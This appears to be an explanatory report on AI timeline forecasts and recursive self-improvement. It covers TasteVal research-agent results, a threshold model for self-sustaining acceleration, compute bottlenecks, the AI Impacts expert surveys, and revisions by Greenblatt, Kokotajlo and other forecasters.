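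The quality of the final results improved much more slowly than the speed at which models reached a good result. Measured against the best expert's result, quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up. The two trends can differ because the last improvements in a long run usually take the most computing time. If an expert spends 20 hours on a tiny final gain, a model that reaches the same result early can save half the computing time even if it never does much better.

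Thinking can partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, reason longer between experiments, it used its computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose 53%. The interval for the efficiency estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from simply guessing the previous experiment's score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

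The tasks came with a reliable score, which made them easier than real research in one important way. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and made the models work out their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, because they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied.

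None of the 540 final results that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the field. Most combined known methods or adjusted their settings. The human experts invented nothing either, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to come up with something new. The finding still matters for forecasts, because a trend built on combining known ideas could slow once the good combinations run out.

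TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test the separate skill of choosing which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The estimated figure for other people was 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

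### When improvement feeds on itself

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate even without more people or chips. AI systems add to research effort, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so acceleration depends on which effect is larger. Davidson's test for acceleration was whether the returns to research are above 1 once AI does all the research.

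*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the test to the present, when AI does only part of the work. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × g × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so r equals 1. The term g is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The term k is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, and is estimated at 6.5 from data on past models.

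With these values, g must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Each doubling of efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points, to the models' capabilities. When r is 1, research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, because the next improvements are harder to find. The 4.5-point gain must therefore be enough on its own to double research effort.

The paper estimates that the actual productivity gain has been at most about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when METR's trial found no speedup. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's engineers reported, it rose about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Doubling efficiency would then multiply research effort by only 1.5, and growth would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

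This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort grows threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% estimate would already exceed. If efficiency grows only 1.6-fold, the threshold is about 36%. Correcting the engineers' fourfold estimate to 2.7-fold would lower the gain to 6% per point, below even the 7% threshold. According to the paper, g should rise as models improve, so acceleration could still come soon even if g is too low today.

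TasteVal adds a route that the calculation left out. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since December 2025. Each point therefore makes the computing power used for experiments about 15% more effective. If AI ran all the research and the trend applied to large-scale work, that gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration over most of the range of plausible assumptions. If a third of the budget still paid for human researchers, the gain would be enough only under the more favourable assumptions, and it would not be enough under any of them if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

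### Scarce computing power and divided work

Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a product. If agents produce ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stays the same, companies will have to delay testing most ideas or run smaller tests.

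How much this slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and the one attempt to estimate that from company data was inconclusive. TasteVal suggests that thinking can replace some experiments, at least in small projects. But a gain in experimental efficiency also has to carry over to models thousands of times larger, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Uneven progress creates another bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute by slightly less than half. Progress looks explosive for a while, then almost stops until someone improves the other process. Routines such as FlashAttention are good targets for agents because their speed is easy to measure, but they can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

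In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even with plenty of chips, millions of automated researchers could still be held back by the difficulty of splitting up their work, coordinating it and combining the results. Models of an intelligence explosion usually leave out this difficulty.

Amdahl's law, originally about the gain from giving a job to many processors at once, also limits the gain from adding researchers. If 1% of a research project has to happen in sequence, a million researchers can make it at most 100 times as fast. Experiments often have to happen in sequence because each result determines what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster allows only more experiments in each round. Copying the researcher doesn't reduce the number of rounds needed, though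 choosing better experiments can.

Faster AI research also may not make AI improve as quickly at most jobs. Agents improve fastest at tasks with a clear score, including much of the work of making training cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore describes it as plausible that these narrow abilities could accelerate while broader ones lag for lack of suitable data. In that case, AGI in Irpan's sense would still not arrive until the broader abilities caught up.

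## 2016 to 2026: how expert forecasts moved

GPT-3 helped persuade Irpan to bring his forecast forward, but machine learning researchers as a group hardly moved theirs. In a 2016 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, they gave the same chance for 2060. Their forecast changed much more in the next survey, in 2023, after ChatGPT was released.

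### Three surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran these surveys with almost the same questions each time and invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 results. Respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. They could ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and in the later surveys they had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

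| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the wider pool doesn't explain the change in forecasts.

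Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in late 2019, a few months before GPT-3. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), its respondents put the 50% date at 2060. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, which means much of the data is not directly comparable. Researchers brought forward their forecasts for several near-term milestones, a sign of growing optimism even before GPT-3, but those first contacted in 2019 held much the same views on advanced AI as the 2016 respondents.

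Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, moved one year earlier on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. The gap is partly because most of the tasks were already expected within about ten years. But it also suggests that respondents had changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would do next.

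The single year in each headline also hides wide disagreement. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. Analysts get one date from all the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

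There may be newer data. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent surveys, and Grace replied that the results of one from 2024 "should be out soon". The journal version of the 2023 paper, published three months later, covers only 2022 and 2023.

### What researchers thought had caused the progress

The surveys also compared the causes of progress directly. In 2016, respondents had to imagine that one input had been scarcer over the previous ten years and estimate how much less AI would have advanced. Each person answered three of the five parts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians:

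| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort, such as 500 researchers instead of 1,000 | 30% | 71 |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on making training datasets larger and more available | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms, as if insights came half as often | 50% | 59 |

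Compute and algorithms had equal estimated effects on progress, which agrees with Irpan's 2015 guess that each would supply half. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 answers, the fall in computing costs had the largest estimated effect, while algorithms and researcher effort had the smallest. Irpan's guesses also shifted toward compute, to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024. But the 2023 answers were still fairly even across the five inputs, and Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

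The 2016 medians add up to 210%, so these percentages are not shares of the credit. The logarithmic method attributed about 62% of past growth to compute and 38% to algorithms. By that estimate, halving the growth of compute would have reduced progress by 31%, and halving algorithmic progress would have reduced it by 19%. The median answer was 50% for each, as if each had been responsible for all the progress. Respondents may have thought that neither is much use without the other. Some probably misunderstood the question, because in 2023 suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%.

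The parts also differ in the size of the change they describe. The part on computing makes hardware four times as expensive at the end of the decade, while the part on researchers halves their number. None of the parts separates labelled from unlabelled data or mentions tools. The part on datasets, which in 2016 were mostly labelled, is the closest to Irpan's argument. Respondents thought that halving the work on datasets would have done more harm than halving the number of researchers, so they too seem to have seen data as a serious limit.

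### Forecasts before and after famous models

People can change their forecasts on the website Metaculus at any time, so it should record reactions to events better than a survey every few years. One question there is when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. Grace and colleagues give the median forecast as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The 2023 figure comes from a review published seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and they looked up the 2025 figure that January, four months after o1. The median fell by eight years over a period that included both GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, and we can't tell from two readings how much of the fall was due to each.

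In August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, readers of the forum LessWrong posted forecasts of when general AI would arrive, drawn as probability curves. The thread recorded their views at only one time, so it can't show how much GPT-3 had changed them.

Even a daily record of forecasts would not show why they changed. ChatGPT was pretrained on unlabelled text, improved with human ratings, trained with a great deal of compute, and sold as a product that people wanted. Suppose three forecasters all moved from 2050 to 2040 the week after its release. One was impressed by how much a model could learn without labels, another by how few human ratings it took to make the model useful, and the third expected investors to pay for more chips. If developers later ran out of text, only the first would have a strong reason to return to a later date. Researchers can learn which cause forecasters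 credit only by reading the explanations that some of them give.

### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published unusually detailed reasons for moving his forecast both earlier and later. His forecast is for the full automation of AI research and development, which would come before AGI or at about the same time.

| Date of forecast | Chance of full automation by the start of 2029 |
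|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | 15% |
| March 2026 | 26% |

Both revisions rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was plausible by then, if developers scaled up reinforcement learning and made very large training runs work. Progress had been fast, with the horizon doubling every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 in 2024, but it had not made a large jump. He expected it to double every 170 days from then on. At that rate, models would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

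He also thought that pretraining was giving weaker returns than before, partly because GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model. A reader asked whether this gave too much weight to a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a model that was cheap to run rather than the best it could build, and this objection looked stronger within months.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains the move back. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both better than Greenblatt had expected, and Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. He had also built a program that organises many agents, and used it on two very large software projects. The agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work on the projects, although the code was low quality.

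Checking these tasks was easy and took few resources. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program, see what fails and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks, if the tasks needed few new ideas, to be about four times longer than on METR's own tasks. He now thinks the horizons are about 20 times longer.

Most AI research is harder to check, because it takes expensive experiments or good judgement about which idea to try. On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. Greenblatt therefore expects excellent performance on easily checked software alone to speed up AI research only moderately. His median for "AI R&D parity" is early 2031. A company reaches parity when it would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020.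 In 2022, Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2040. She now expects a comparable milestone in early 2030.

Greenblatt first lowered his estimate from 25% to 15%, then raised it to 26% in his second revision. He describes his numbers as unstable, and had moved them somewhat later again in the week before he published. These changes are a fair indication of how far one careful forecaster's view can shift in response to a few months of model releases.

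### How the AI Futures model gets from coding to dates

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. At the end of 2025 it published a model that turns trends in coding into dates. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In outline, the calculation is a loop:

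1. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency determine effective compute.
2. More effective compute gives a longer time horizon for coding, fitted to METR's data. Above a chosen length, the systems count as an Automated Coder.
3. AI and human coding labour combine with the compute available for experiments to determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. "Research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one.
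5. What it learns raises efficiency, with each improvement harder to find than the last, and the calculation returns to step 1.

In the third step, the need for chips to run experiments limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Once coding is automatic, research accelerates further mainly through AI systems that also have better research taste. This leads to the model's later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

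In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had released updated measurements that showed a faster trend, and newly tested models had continued it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

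A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the best 80% time horizon in April 2026 as 1.5 hours. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

| Horizon required | Time to double | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 5.5 years |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | 4.0 years |
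| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | 3.5 years |
| 1 year | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 10.4 | 2.2 years |

The faster doubling brings the forecast forward by a year and a half, and the lower requirement by another half a year, but a steady trend still leads only to late 2029. To get to mid-2028, the doublings have to speed up. The 10% in the last row is an invented figure that happens to produce a date matching Kokotajlo's. Doublings could speed up because AI accelerates research, or because a system that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely.

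This was one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt in 2025. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that the second effect would make doublings twice as fast before models could reliably do month-long tasks, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. By 2026 Greenblatt thought it had already begun on easily checked software.

The model's explicit assumptions make it easier to criticise than a gut feeling. But the required horizon is still a judgement, and the change from three years to one, based on a single impressive AI model, might be reversed. The agreement between Kokotajlo and Greenblatt is also weaker evidence than it looks, since both were reacting to the same METR data and many of the same AI models.

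### The reasons of 2020 and of 2026

| Subject | Irpan in 2020 | Forecasters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | A main reason for an earlier date | Greenblatt discusses pretraining; Kokotajlo's list doesn't mention it |
| Tools | A correction to a forecast that had ignored them | AI that writes code is the main milestone and speeds up later research |
| Compute | 65% of progress | Still growing fast, though Greenblatt expects growth to slow within about three years |
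| Scarce resource | Labels | Cheap ways to check work, and good judgement |
| Main evidence | GPT-3's abilities and a gut feeling | METR's time horizons and experience with coding agents |

Forecasters have mostly stopped citing unsupervised learning by name as a reason for their forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* attributes recent advances to growing computing power and more people working on algorithms. Kokotajlo cites how fast coding ability is growing, however developers achieve it. A time horizon reflects the combined effect of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the software around the model, so a forecaster can extend the trend without deciding which matters most.

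Greenblatt still thinks pretraining is important. Agents make poor decisions when the right answer isn't obvious, and he suspects that this kind of judgement comes mostly from pretraining, except in fields where developers have done a lot of reinforcement learning. He estimates that progress in pretraining accounts for a third to a half of the overall speed of AI progress. He expected fast progress in 2026 partly because developers would use much more compute, probably mostly for pretraining. His view matches Irpan's 2024 description of unsupervised learning as a method whose progress depends on compute.

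The old worry about labels now applies to checks on an agent's work. An easy check shows whether an agent's output is right, just as a label showed whether an image classifier's was. Greenblatt points out that such checks help both when developers train a model and when the finished model tests its own work. Forecasters who expect fast progress are most confident about work that can be checked this way.

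The role of tools in these forecasts has changed most clearly. In 2016 the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 1% chance that machines could do an AI researcher's job within 20 years. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo now put the automation of that job first in their forecasts, and everything they predict after it depends on how much it speeds up research. METR (2025) asked 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. However, the change concerns only AI assistants. The other tools on Irpan's list, code libraries and shared models, hardly appear in these forecasts, presumably because the trends already include their effects.

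Researchers remained about evenly divided between 2016 and 2023 on whether AI progress would greatly speed up further progress. In 2016, 50% of respondents gave at least an even chance that such a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2023, 53% did, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). But their expected date for automating AI researchers became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, shifting by more than the date for surgeons, shop assistants or truck drivers.

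### Those who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters expected it in 2047.

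The panel's median forecast of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Under that condition, the experts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8, the probability that AGI arrives this century, gives overall chances of 40% and 60%. Interpolating between them puts the overall median at about 2057.

The panel's opinion has moved slowly. In mid-2025, experts rated AI's likely importance by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-point scale, and nine months later the same people rated it at 8.06. They may have underestimated progress in coding. Their median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

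Other forecasts are much earlier. RAND (2025) gives 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window for AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a forecasting survey about 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That standard is demanding, so definitions can't explain why they expected it 20 years before the panel's experts expected AGI. The gap may have more to do with the kind of person who volunteers for a survey about AI progress.

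Some individuals also expect a long wait. Ege Erdil, who helped measure algorithmic progress in computer vision, expects AGI to take several decades because he doubts that software research can speed up much without more computing power and more data from real work. LeCun considers language models a dead end. Irpan's median forecast in 2024 was still 2045, to allow for the possibility that scaling falls short.

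AI Futures Project reports that, in the survey about 2025, people with short timelines were as a group about right on benchmark scores, but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how prominent AI would be to the public. Being right about one year's benchmarks is only weak evidence about when AI will be able to do nearly all work.
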